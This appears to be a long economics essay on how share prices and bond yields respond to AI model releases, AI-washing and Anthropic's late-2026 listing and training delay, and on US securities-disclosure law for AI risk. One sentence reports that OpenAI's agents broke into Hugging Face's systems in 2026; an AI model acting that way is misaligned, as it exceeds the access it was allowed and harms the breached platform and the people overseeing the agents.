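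The measured market response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 depends on whose shares a researcher studies. R1 was an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, and its reported costs were unusually low. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes large falls in the shares of AI suppliers such as chipmakers and data-centre companies, as investors reconsidered how much computing AI would need. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that the release benefited likely users of AI, with US companies that had much to gain from generative AI rising by 1.2 percent relative to those with little to gain. The benefit was larger for companies short of finance. It was also larger for companies worried about exposing confidential information, since they can run an open model on their own machines.

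Another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 at prices close to those of the leading American models. This time, according to Taboga, the market reaction fell more heavily on rival Chinese AI developers. Both models were credible competitors to the American leaders, so their different prices probably explain the different reactions. Investors responded to each model's implications for other companies' profits, which depended only partly on its technical quality.

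### Firms that a release threatens

In February 2026, IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026). The fall came after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still depend on. IBM and several consulting companies earn money by maintaining such systems or replacing them slowly.

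Gong studied eight such vendors, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle, and sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use old systems. The study used seven software companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, as the benchmark instead of the whole market. Day 0 was 24 February.

| Event window | Vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| Day −1 to day +1 | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| Day 0 to day +1 | −0.92% | +0.26% |
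| Day −3 to day +3 | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Leaving out 23 February, the day CNBC covered the story, removes 5.5 percentage points, which is most of the vendors' loss. The event date of 24 February is most likely one day too late. The fall was real, but the table shows how much a published result can depend on the date a researcher chooses.

Gong also focused on this event partly because it separated the groups of companies most sharply. That is reasonable for illustrating a method, but the most dramatic case will overstate the typical effect. The vendors lost 2.22 percent around 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar on using Claude for service work, and almost nothing around 5 March, when it published a report on AI and jobs.

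The financial companies do not fit the theory well. Cheaper modernisation should help a bank that has put off replacing its old systems, yet these companies' shares fell in the main February window and lost another 3.06 percent around the March report. Gong suggests that investors had begun to worry about the cost of reorganising. That may be right, but Gong offered the explanation after seeing the result. The eight vendors are also in one industry and their shares all fell on the same day, so they are far from independent, unlike the firms in the worked example. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

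Even so, the episode matters for how companies talk about their models, because investors evidently took a claim about capability seriously. Anthropic said that its product could do a certain kind of work, and shareholders in other companies lost billions of dollars before anyone could know how well it did that work. Anthropic was still private, so it had no share price from which to measure what it gained from investors believing the claim.

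### Concrete plans and empty claims

The average share price response to AI announcements covers both companies that have built something and companies that have only added "AI" to a press release. Several researchers have tried to separate the two groups, mostly by reading company filings.

In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues read the business descriptions in annual reports filed between 2005 and 2018 by companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index. They classified each mention of AI by hand. Actionable mentions described a concrete plan to use AI, speculative ones gave no usable detail, and irrelevant ones did not concern the company's own use of AI. About 60 percent of the mentions were actionable.

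The study measured success by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. It rises when investors expect the company to earn more from those assets. Companies that introduced actionable mentions of AI gained value, most of all the first time, and then spent more on research and filed more patents. Speculative mentions had no effect. Companies that stayed silent or vague while their competitors described concrete plans lost value relative to those competitors.

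The result for competitors is most relevant to a race between AI developers, because it means that a company can be worse off for standing still. However, the method cannot fully separate the effect of describing an AI project in an annual report from the effect of the project itself, which investors may have learned of from customers, job advertisements or the press. Basnet and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and checked that values were not rising beforehand, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. The sample also ends four years before ChatGPT's release, when mentions of AI were rarer and probably more informative.

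More recent valuation figures are consistent with theirs, at least for technology companies. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), technology companies at the lowest level of real AI adoption had a Tobin's Q 13.0 percent higher than those that had barely adopted it, rising only to 15.4 percent higher at the deepest level. Companies in other industries showed no such premium at low and middle levels of adoption. At the deepest level their valuations were lower, but most of that was due to two companies with troubles of their own, Align Technology and Paycom. These figures don't show that AI raised valuations, because successful technology companies can also afford more AI.

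Enthusiastic wording about AI seems to add little to share prices. In *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation*, a student project on the S&P 500, Kanzian and Klotzke (2026) found higher long-term valuations at companies that wrote more about AI in their annual reports, but no short-term abnormal return from a more positive tone. In Chen's Chinese sample, companies announcing finished projects did about 12 percentage points better over 20 trading days than those with projects still under way. The difference over the first five days was smaller and not significant. Investors may need a few weeks to distinguish working products from promised ones.

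Companies that engage in AI washing exploit that delay. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, looked for AI washing among non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They counted AI terms in each company's financial reports and multiplied the count by an exaggeration score that an AI model assigned based on the company's investor slides. They compared this measure of talk with a measure of action, built from patents on core algorithms, AI assets on the balance sheet and the pay of key technical staff.

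Talking more about AI did not predict doing more with it later. The gap between talk and action was wider at companies that had difficulty raising money, which had the most to gain from a higher share price. Shares of the companies with the most suspicious claims did better than expected at first and then worse. Wen and Guo trace the reversal to long-term investors such as social security funds, which visited the companies, found little to support the claims and sold. Analysts then cut their ratings, and small investors followed.

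The order of events is more certain than their timing. In the paper's introduction, the gain comes three to six months after disclosure and the loss six to twelve months after, but in the abstract, the sell-off comes within 180 days of a quarterly earnings announcement. The score also depends partly on an AI model's assessment of a slide, so it will misjudge some honest companies. But the pattern matches Li's earlier work on US companies, which Wen and Guo summarise. In that work, AI talk raised returns around earnings announcements, but only companies with real AI investment kept a gain over the next 180 trading days.

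This result and the finding by Basnet and colleagues that vague mentions have no effect can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A rise in share price that reverses after some months may not show up in a yearly valuation, and investors before 2018 had less reason to get excited about the word "AI" than investors after ChatGPT.

This kind of test is unlikely to catch frontier developers, since nobody doubts that a company spending billions of dollars on training is really developing AI. They are tempted instead to exaggerate what the next model will do, and none of these studies measures that kind of exaggeration.

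### Why the averages may mislead

Companies choose when to announce AI projects, and this can bias the results in either direction. If a manager waits until AI shares are popular, the announcement will appear to have caused a rise that was already under way. Another manager may announce a project to distract from poor sales, and the project will then appear to have caused a fall in the share price that was due to the sales. Such choices could partly explain both the European loss and the Chinese gain.

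Other news often arrives on the same day as an AI announcement. Chen sensibly dropped every announcement within seven days of a company's financial report, but this doesn't exclude news about contracts, management changes or competitors. The problem is worse for annual reports, which contain hundreds of facts besides the mention of AI. Studies that track a company's value for years after that mention rely on the assumption that no other changes coincided with it.

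Researchers and journals also favor studies that find an effect. The two studies here that found no significant average effect from announcements are a working paper and a student thesis. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with similar results elsewhere never reaching a journal. If so, the true average return is probably closer to zero than the published literature suggests.

Student theses help correct this bias because students have to submit them whatever the results, but they are also checked less. Chen reports in the abstract that smaller companies gained more, but in the thesis's regressions they did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than medium-sized ones. The thesis's averages and medians are simple calculations, so they are more trustworthy than its explanations for them.

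### What a manager could infer

A manager at an established company has little reason to expect that announcing an AI project will raise the share price in the following days. The largest sample, which is European, shows a small loss, and the only large gain occurred in one market during a short period of investor excitement. A detailed plan that the company can carry out is more likely to raise the price, particularly if competitors have already published theirs. In that case, investors are rewarding the project, and the announcement only lets them see it sooner.

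A manager who intends to sell shares soon, whether personally or on the company's behalf, can still benefit from a price rise that reverses after six months. The Chinese evidence suggests that exaggeration can sometimes produce such a rise. Whoever buys the shares bears the later loss. This is one reason securities law penalises false claims about AI, and why lawyers take a particular interest in what companies say before a share offering.

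An abnormal return measures only the news that investors did not expect, so the small size of these effects is easy to misread for frontier developers. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its debut, and a new model would add $20 billion to its value. If investors consider the release 90 percent likely, the share price already includes $18 billion of the gain. Releasing the model adds the remaining $2 billion, or 0.1 percent, which no event study of a single company could detect. Cancelling it would cost $18 billion, or 0.9 percent. Once investors expect a steady run of new models, keeping to the schedule hardly raises a company's market value, while abandoning it could lower that value much more.

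## How share prices respond when a company warns or slows down

On Monday 30 November 2026, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model, and its shares closed almost 16 percent higher. A company whose value depends on a steady run of new models should lose value when it delays one. Much else happened to the stock that day, however, so the rise may not show how shareholders judged the delay. If shareholders did value caution that highly, commercial pressure would be a poor excuse for speed.

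### What Anthropic delayed and what it held back

Amodei (2026) made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that a halt to AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He proposed principles for a federal law and described steps that Anthropic had already taken. News reports often treated two of these steps as one.

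According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. Even without the delay, customers probably could not have bought this model for months.

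Under the hold, Anthropic stopped putting new frontier models on general sale until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. This delayed some launches, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays". The hold could reduce sales much sooner than the training delay, although it did not affect models that customers were already using, such as Fable 5.2.

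Investors already knew some of this. The October prospectus had disclosed a training delay of more than a month, as Tech Trenches pointed out. When Amodei rang the opening bell on 19 November, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The new information was mainly the January date, the proposals for a law and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

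### Anthropic's price since the listing

Estimates of Anthropic's value fell for weeks before it listed. Prospective buyers put it at up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers (2026), and at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent, and the estimates dropped to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) links the fall in technology shares after the midterm elections to fears that the new Congress would crack down on AI. The prospectus, which warned of existential risk, came out in the same weeks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also lowered the estimates.

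Demand recovered enough for Anthropic to price its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The widely reported first-day valuation of $2 trillion included stock options and similar rights; existing shares alone were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close.

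| Date (2026) | Price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, reached $115.10, closed at $97.17 | First day of trading |
| 24 November | Fell below $83 for the first time | |
| 25 November | Low of $73.85 | Arete Research began coverage with a price target of $300 |
| 27 November | Closed at $91.88 | |
| 30 November | Opened at $96.62, closed at $106.45 | Amodei's essay; entry into MSCI's indexes at the close |
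| 2 December | Closed at $111.78 | |
| 3 December | Reached $123.20, closed at $121.04 | US guidance on new encryption standards |
| 4 December | $123.93 during trading | Nasdaq had announced entry into the Nasdaq 100 for 21 December |

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the highest and lowest share prices of the first week. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) gives the prices around the weekend before the essay, and Yicai's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026) gives the latest price.

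From the high on the first day to the low on 25 November, the shares lost 36 percent without any comparable safety announcement. SpaceX's shares swung just as widely after its listing. The company sold them at $135 in June, and they rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 by November. When a newly listed company has a short record and a disputed value, its share price can change a lot on very little news.

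### Why the rise on 30 November proves little

Amodei argues that Anthropic can use "market-like forces" to push competitors towards safer practices. His main example is recruitment, where rivals copy a practice once they hear that candidates chose Anthropic because of it. If caution also raised a company's share price, that would be a far stronger incentive, so it matters whether the essay caused the jump.

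The rebound began before the essay appeared. On Friday 27 November the shares closed 24 percent above Wednesday's low, so more than half of the climb from $73.85 to $106.45 came before anyone outside the company had read about the January date. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, cites CNBC as saying that Monday was the second session in a row with a double-digit gain.

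Index funds also had to buy Anthropic shares on Monday. These funds hold the shares in an index, and MSCI, whose indexes are among the most widely copied, was adding Anthropic as of that day's close. To match the index, funds try to buy near the closing price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that this automatic demand pushes prices up.

The timing of the rise fits index buying better than a reaction to the essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before regular trading began. The shares opened 5 percent up by MarketBeat's figures, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) put the early gain at roughly 7 percent. The shares kept climbing until the close. Investors can read news of a delay in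 a minute, so most of its effect should come at the open. But about two-thirds of the day's gain came later, when index funds and traders anticipating their purchases had more reason to buy.

The index explanation also has a weakness. MSCI had announced the change well in advance, so traders who expected heavy buying could have bought the week before. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 percent on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Index buying probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

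Rumours also circulated in the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Nolan reported that Anthropic had not confirmed this and that some experts thought the claims overblown. The rumours had some basis. By 3 December, Anthropic had found weaknesses in some advanced encryption standards and presented new methods of attack for future quantum computers, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026). An investor who bought on Monday because of the rumours was paying for a more capable model, which is nearly the opposite of paying for caution.

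MarketBeat also listed a general rebound in AI shares and an analyst's view that Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $90 billion. An event study would remove the market's part of the rise, but nobody could run one on 30 November, because the six earlier trading sessions gave only five daily returns, far too few to estimate a normal return. Once enough months have passed after the essay, economists could use those as their benchmark instead, but this would not separate the essay's effect from that of everything else that happened on the same Monday.

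Five volatile days allow a rough estimate of how unusual the jump was. If daily returns had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 percent in those weeks, a move of at least 16 percent in either direction would happen by chance between one day in twenty and one day in nine.

The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. CNA's figures imply about 13.3 billion existing shares, so a rise of $14.57 a share added about $195 billion to Anthropic's market value. That is nearly three years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It is hard to see why six weeks of extra work on security and alignment should be worth so much to shareholders.

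The price could not have shown the cost of the delay either. A six-week shift in Anthropic's whole growth path would cost at most about $2.8 billion in a quarter like the third, or 0.2 percent of the company's market value on the Friday before. A loss that small would not be detectable in a stock that moves by 8 percent on a day without much news. Tech Trenches conceded that the rise could not be divided between the essay and index buying, but it went too far in concluding that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost".

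Some of the gain may still be due to the essay. *Anthropic-Aktie (2026)*, an article on a German investors' website, suggests that investors expect regulators to favour a company that puts safety before speed, though it calls this an interpretation it cannot prove. Amodei's proposed law would also make rivals wait, so Anthropic would lose less ground to them through its own delays. Or investors may have taken the delay as a sign of strength. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that some weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company improving that quickly is hurt less by losing six weeks. In each of these cases, shareholders would be rewarding something that came with the delay rather than the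 added safety.

There is little evidence that management expected the share price to jump. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares at an average of $90.60 on 27 November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. He would have received about $13 million more at Monday's close. Executives often schedule such sales long in advance, so the date is weak evidence of what he expected.

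The rise has lasted. Shares fell in early trading on 1 December but ended that day higher, and they gained another 14 percent between Monday 30 November, the day of the essay, and the close on 3 December. Investors could learn more from two events later in December. On the 15th, restrictions on early owners expire and up to 303 million shares become available for sale. On the 21st, Anthropic enters the Nasdaq 100 and FTSE Russell indexes. A large jump on the 21st without any safety news would make the index explanation for 30 November more convincing.

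### Incidents, warnings and other companies' shares

For Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, there seem to be no good estimates of how shares respond when the company or a partner discloses an AI incident. The effects may be too small to measure. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2 percent. An incident would have to cost shareholders about $70 billion before the one-day move stood out from normal variation. A lawsuit, some lost contracts and a week of bad press would cost far less. If a very large company's share price barely moves after an incident, that is therefore poor evidence that its investors don't care.

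OpenAI had no listed shares when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source software platform, in the summer of 2026. WGCU reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's listing after the incident. If the incident was the reason, OpenAI's investors had to wait longer to sell because of it, an effect that can't be seen in any share price. Investors were also becoming uneasy about OpenAI's finances, which may have been reason enough to postpone the listing.

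A warning about a powerful model can raise other companies' share prices. Some cybersecurity stocks rose on 3 December as technology companies urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). US agencies said at the same time that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use. The gain makes sense even if the danger is years away, because customers who have to replace their encryption need people and products to do it. But only some of the companies gained, the evidence covers a single day, and nobody has adjusted the figures for the market's rise. A different warning could hurt the same firms if investors concluded that an AI model would do their work more cheaply.

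Share prices have moved more visibly with the prospect of regulation. The fall in technology stocks after the midterm elections is one example, if NPR's explanation is right. A better-documented example is the losses Shen measured at AI-focused companies after President Biden's executive order. Investors have reason to care about such news because a rule that delays releases or forbids some uses lowers profits.

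### Why shares can hardly price extinction

Suppose an investor is convinced AI will kill everyone within ten years. She could sell Anthropic's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. She could not collect or spend any profit after extinction, and she may lose heavily if she is wrong. She profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to trade, so she is betting on their opinions.

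A shareholder who buys Anthropic can lose at most what she paid, whether the company's models ruin the company or cause a global catastrophe. Harm to other people enters her calculation only through the risk of lawsuits and regulation, and there would be neither after human extinction.

Economists can state this more exactly. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard theory in which the price of an asset is the expected value of its future payments, each weighted by how much people will want the money when it arrives. They add a date T, after which owning assets no longer matters. T can arrive through "doom", meaning extinction, or through "bliss", in which AI makes goods so plentiful that money loses its use. The price today of a payment Y due in h years is then

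price = E[ β^h × u′(C_h) / u′(C_0) × Y × 1{h ≤ T} ]

E is the expected value, and β is patience, a number slightly below 1 that gives later years less weight. The fraction is the usefulness of an extra dollar in year h, when people consume C_h, divided by its usefulness today, and it falls as people grow richer. The last term is 1 if the payment arrives before T and 0 if it arrives after.

That last term is the same for every asset with the same payment date, whether Anthropic, a supermarket chain or the US government owes the money. If investors came to believe in an additional 1 percent chance of extinction each year, independent of everything else, a payment due in ten years would lose about 10 percent of its value, and one due in thirty years about 26 percent. Shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future would fall somewhat further than others, but most of the fall would be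 common to all assets. An event study removes the market's movement, so it would also remove most of the effect of extinction risk.

In this theory, prices would also move the same way whether investors feared extinction or expected paradise, because assets become useless in both.

Investors can price smaller catastrophes more easily. If Anthropic's models helped carry out a cyberattack, the company could face lawsuits, lost customers and a ban on sales while the rest of the economy kept running. A short seller who had bet on this could collect, and other shares would keep most of their value. Share prices can therefore reflect the part of severe risk that would cost the developer money in a world that survives.

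### Growth, doom and interest rates

Someone who expects the world to end would do better to borrow for thirty years and spend the money now than to sell shares short. If many people tried this, interest rates would rise. Someone who expects AI to make her much richer also has a reason to borrow, since she can easily repay the loan from a larger income. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning in 2024 to argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy, whether for better or worse.

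In the simplified version that Andrews and Farboodi work with, the long-term real rate is roughly

real rate = impatience + annual probability of doom or bliss + γ × expected growth − an allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. The uncertainty term is negative because people who are unsure of their future income save more, which pushes rates down. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 2 and uncertainty left out, the numbers look like this:

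| What investors expect | Growth per year | Chance of doom or bliss per year | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1.5% | 0% | 4% |
| A boom driven by AI | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Serious danger from AI | 1.5% | 5% | 9% |

The argument is attractive mainly because a boom and a danger would each raise interest rates by several percentage points, which would be hard to miss in the bond market. Interest rates apply to the whole economy, so they could reflect a danger that cancels out when one share is compared with another.

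The link between growth and interest rates is weaker in practice than in the formula. Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher in countries with faster growth, but Andrews and Farboodi cite other work that found only a modest or even a negative relationship. Central banks, government borrowing and the savings of ageing populations also affect rates. A low rate therefore isn't proof that investors dismiss AI, but it is some evidence that most of them don't expect either extreme soon.

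### Treasury yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates rather than their level. They measured how yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) moved around the main model releases of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. A yield is the annual return a bond offers at its current price. The window starts early because some outsiders try new models before the launch. Fifteen release dates had a complete window.

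To judge whether the changes were unusual, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of dates from the same two years and calculated the median change for each set. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect and their dates were effectively random.

Yields fell. The median decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for most bonds and lasted for at least three weeks after the release. It began two to five days before it. Only long-term bonds gave results that chance could not easily explain:

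| Maturity | p-value, ordinary Treasuries | p-value, inflation-protected Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.231 | – |
| 5 years | 0.231 | 0.128 |
| 10 years | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| 20 years | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| 30 years | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Corporate bond yields fell too. Taken at face value, this suggests that the average release made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of AI ending the world or bringing extreme abundance, or both. Fear that AI would end the world should have pushed yields up.

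The movements were no larger than usual but more consistent in direction. This surprised the researchers, who had expected big changes in both directions if investors were learning something important about the future of AI. It also leaves more room for coincidence, because some other trend in the bond market could produce a run of falls. The windows around the releases overlap and together cover roughly two-thirds of the trading days in the two years. Three of the six release dates in 2023 fall between 3 November and 6 December, when long-term yields were dropping quickly as investors came to expect lower rates from the Federal Reserve.

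Andrews and Farboodi tested for coincidences of this kind. The decline remained when they left out any single date, including 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It kept the same direction when they controlled for economic surprises, expected share-price volatility and the tone of the news, although its statistical significance varied. They found no similar decline around the Federal Reserve's meetings or the big technology companies' conferences. The result was stronger in 2023 than in 2024, and for 2024 alone it was no longer significant by the end of the window. These checks make a single unusual event an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out a general fall in yields that happened to coincide with a cluster of releases.

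The implied changes in belief are suspiciously large. If fear of doom or hope of bliss explained everything, the average release lowered the annual probability of such an outcome by 0.208 percentage points, or 3.12 points over 15 releases. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, investors would have had to start 2023 believing that the chance of doom or bliss was at least 3.1 percent a year, or about 27 percent over a decade, which few bond traders can have believed. Adding up overlapping windows probably exaggerates the total, as the researchers acknowledge. A fall in expected growth is the alternative explanation, and the size of the change it requires is more plausible. With γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, but this leaves unexplained why better AI would make people expect slower growth.

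Disappointment with the new models is one possible reason. The researchers checked this against Metaculus, a forecasting website. Around the same releases, its users moved their forecasts for a modest form of general AI to earlier dates, while their forecasts for a more demanding form did not clearly change. The forecasters were not disappointed, though bond traders may think differently.

Other explanations depend on who gains from AI. The theory assumes that people can insure one another against bad luck, but they can't. If investors expected AI to enrich a few owners and threaten many people's jobs, worried workers would save more and wealthy owners might not spend much of their gains. Rates could then fall even as the economy grew faster. Andrews and Farboodi name imperfect risk sharing as a possible explanation but do not test it.

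Treasuries may also be less safe than the theory assumes. Faster growth would raise US government tax revenue and make a default less likely, so good news might lower yields. In that case, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, unless companies became safer by the same amount, but the researchers found no significant change. They also considered whether fund managers had moved into bonds because they expected volatile share prices after a release. Such managers would more likely have bought short-term bonds, whose yields moved least.

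None of this measures the effect of warnings, because the study used release dates, and a release gives investors news about capability, safety and competition at once. Testing warnings the same way would require a list of dates on which companies unexpectedly announced a danger or a delay. Frontier developers have announced few delays so far, and Anthropic's was among the first that shareholders could trade on.

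## What securities law makes a company say

Investors can learn little from share prices about how dangerous a developer's models are, so they depend on what the company tells them. US securities law requires some of those statements and penalizes others if they are false. The law is meant to protect people who trade shares, and any protection it gives others is incidental.

### Which risks a company must describe

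Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, requires companies to publish risk factors. These are the material factors that make buying a company's shares "speculative or risky" (quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights). Item 105 also requires plain English and discourages listing risks that could apply to any business, so a frontier developer should explain how its own models could affect the investment.

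Materiality is hard to judge when an event may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The company Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks before it agreed to a merger, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The court told judges to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity", a phrase it took from an earlier appeals court decision (see the extract in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong).

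Suppose a company is worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was at the close of its first day of trading, and has a 1 percent chance of losing all of that value in an accident with one of its models. The expected loss to shareholders is $13 billion. That is about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and a reasonable investor would want to know about the risk. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be $1.3 million, and the company could probably leave it out of its disclosures.

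The court set no threshold between those two cases. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* points out this gap and adds that jurors who know a disaster happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Nobody can measure the probability of severe harm from AI well enough to say whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million, so a careful lawyer will include the risk.

### Who can sue over a false statement

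Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriting banks can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care, so they have good reason to check the text closely.

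A buyer can claim the difference between what she paid, capped at the offering price, and what she sold for. Someone who bought Anthropic at $111.50 when trading opened and sold at the low of $73.85 lost $37.65 a share. If the prospectus proved false, she could claim at most $9.15, the difference between the $83 offering price and $73.85. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had causes other than the false statements. Someone who still held her shares in early December, when they traded above $120, had no loss to claim.

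She would also have to show that her shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. This will be harder after 15 December, when early owners may start selling their own shares.

Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, covers false statements in any channel, including essays and system cards, if they are connected with trading in the company's shares. But investors who sue must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, that they relied on it, and that the falsehood caused their losses. For widely traded shares, courts can presume that investors relied on the statement by relying on the market price.

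In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. An executive who never mentions severe risk is therefore safer than one who misdescribes it. Silence does not give the same protection in a prospectus, because section 11 also covers omissions.

Estimates such as Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe are opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis, making it misleading. An investor would struggle to prove such an estimate wrong, but might prove that the company had internal evidence against it.

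A 1995 law protects listed companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, if they label the statements as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The statute, published on GovInfo, excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore lacked this protection for its prospectus, but it can use it for forecasts in later reports.

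Companies without the statutory shield can use the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older defence that courts developed. According to the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), it protects a forecast if specific warnings accompany it, and it is available to both private and public companies. Under both rules, warnings help protect optimistic forecasts, so a company that promises more growth gains more from listing what could prevent it.

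### Publicity before an offering

The law also limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Section 5(c) of the Securities Act prohibits offering securities for sale before filing a registration statement, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* explains. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". Regulators interpret "offer" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the stock.

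A company may still publish a limited announcement of the offering under Rule 135, privately gauge large investors' interest and keep releasing its usual business news. Once it has filed publicly, executives can present the offering to investors, but the law restricts written sales material. A company that breaks these rules may have to postpone the offering or buy shares back from investors who demand it.

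Google risked breaking the limits on publicity before a listing in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders days before its shares were listed. The company added the interview to its prospectus as an appendix, so it carried the same liability as the rest of the document. Google also warned investors that it might have to buy back shares.

These limits make it less likely that the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September 2026 were advertising for the company's shares. State of AI argued at the time that companies spend money to suppress such messages and that no underwriter would want one in the weeks before an offering. That argument is persuasive for Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence. It is less persuasive for Amodei's warning about AI that could take over the internet, because that was also a claim about what the technology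 would soon be able to do. The rules do not clearly distinguish arguing about policy from promoting a company's products.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants to reform the gun-jumping rules, which the agency last updated more than 20 years ago, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Looser limits would make statements like Amodei's less risky for a company, so those statements would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

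### Harm that never reaches shareholders

Item 105 and *Basic* both measure a risk by what it could do to the company and its investors. Harm to outsiders counts only as far as it returns to the company, and shareholders' losses stop at the value of their shares. If an accident costs the public H, a share s of that cost returns to the company, and the company is worth V, then

expected loss to shareholders = probability × the smaller of (s × H) and V

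The table assumes a 1 percent chance of an accident and a company worth $1.3 trillion.

| Harm to the public | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to shareholders if all of it returns | If a tenth returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $13 billion | $10 billion |
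| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $13 billion | $13 billion |

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion and removes a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion accident. The public gains $100 billion in expected value, but shareholders gain at most $13 billion, so a board that considered only shareholders' money would reject the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.

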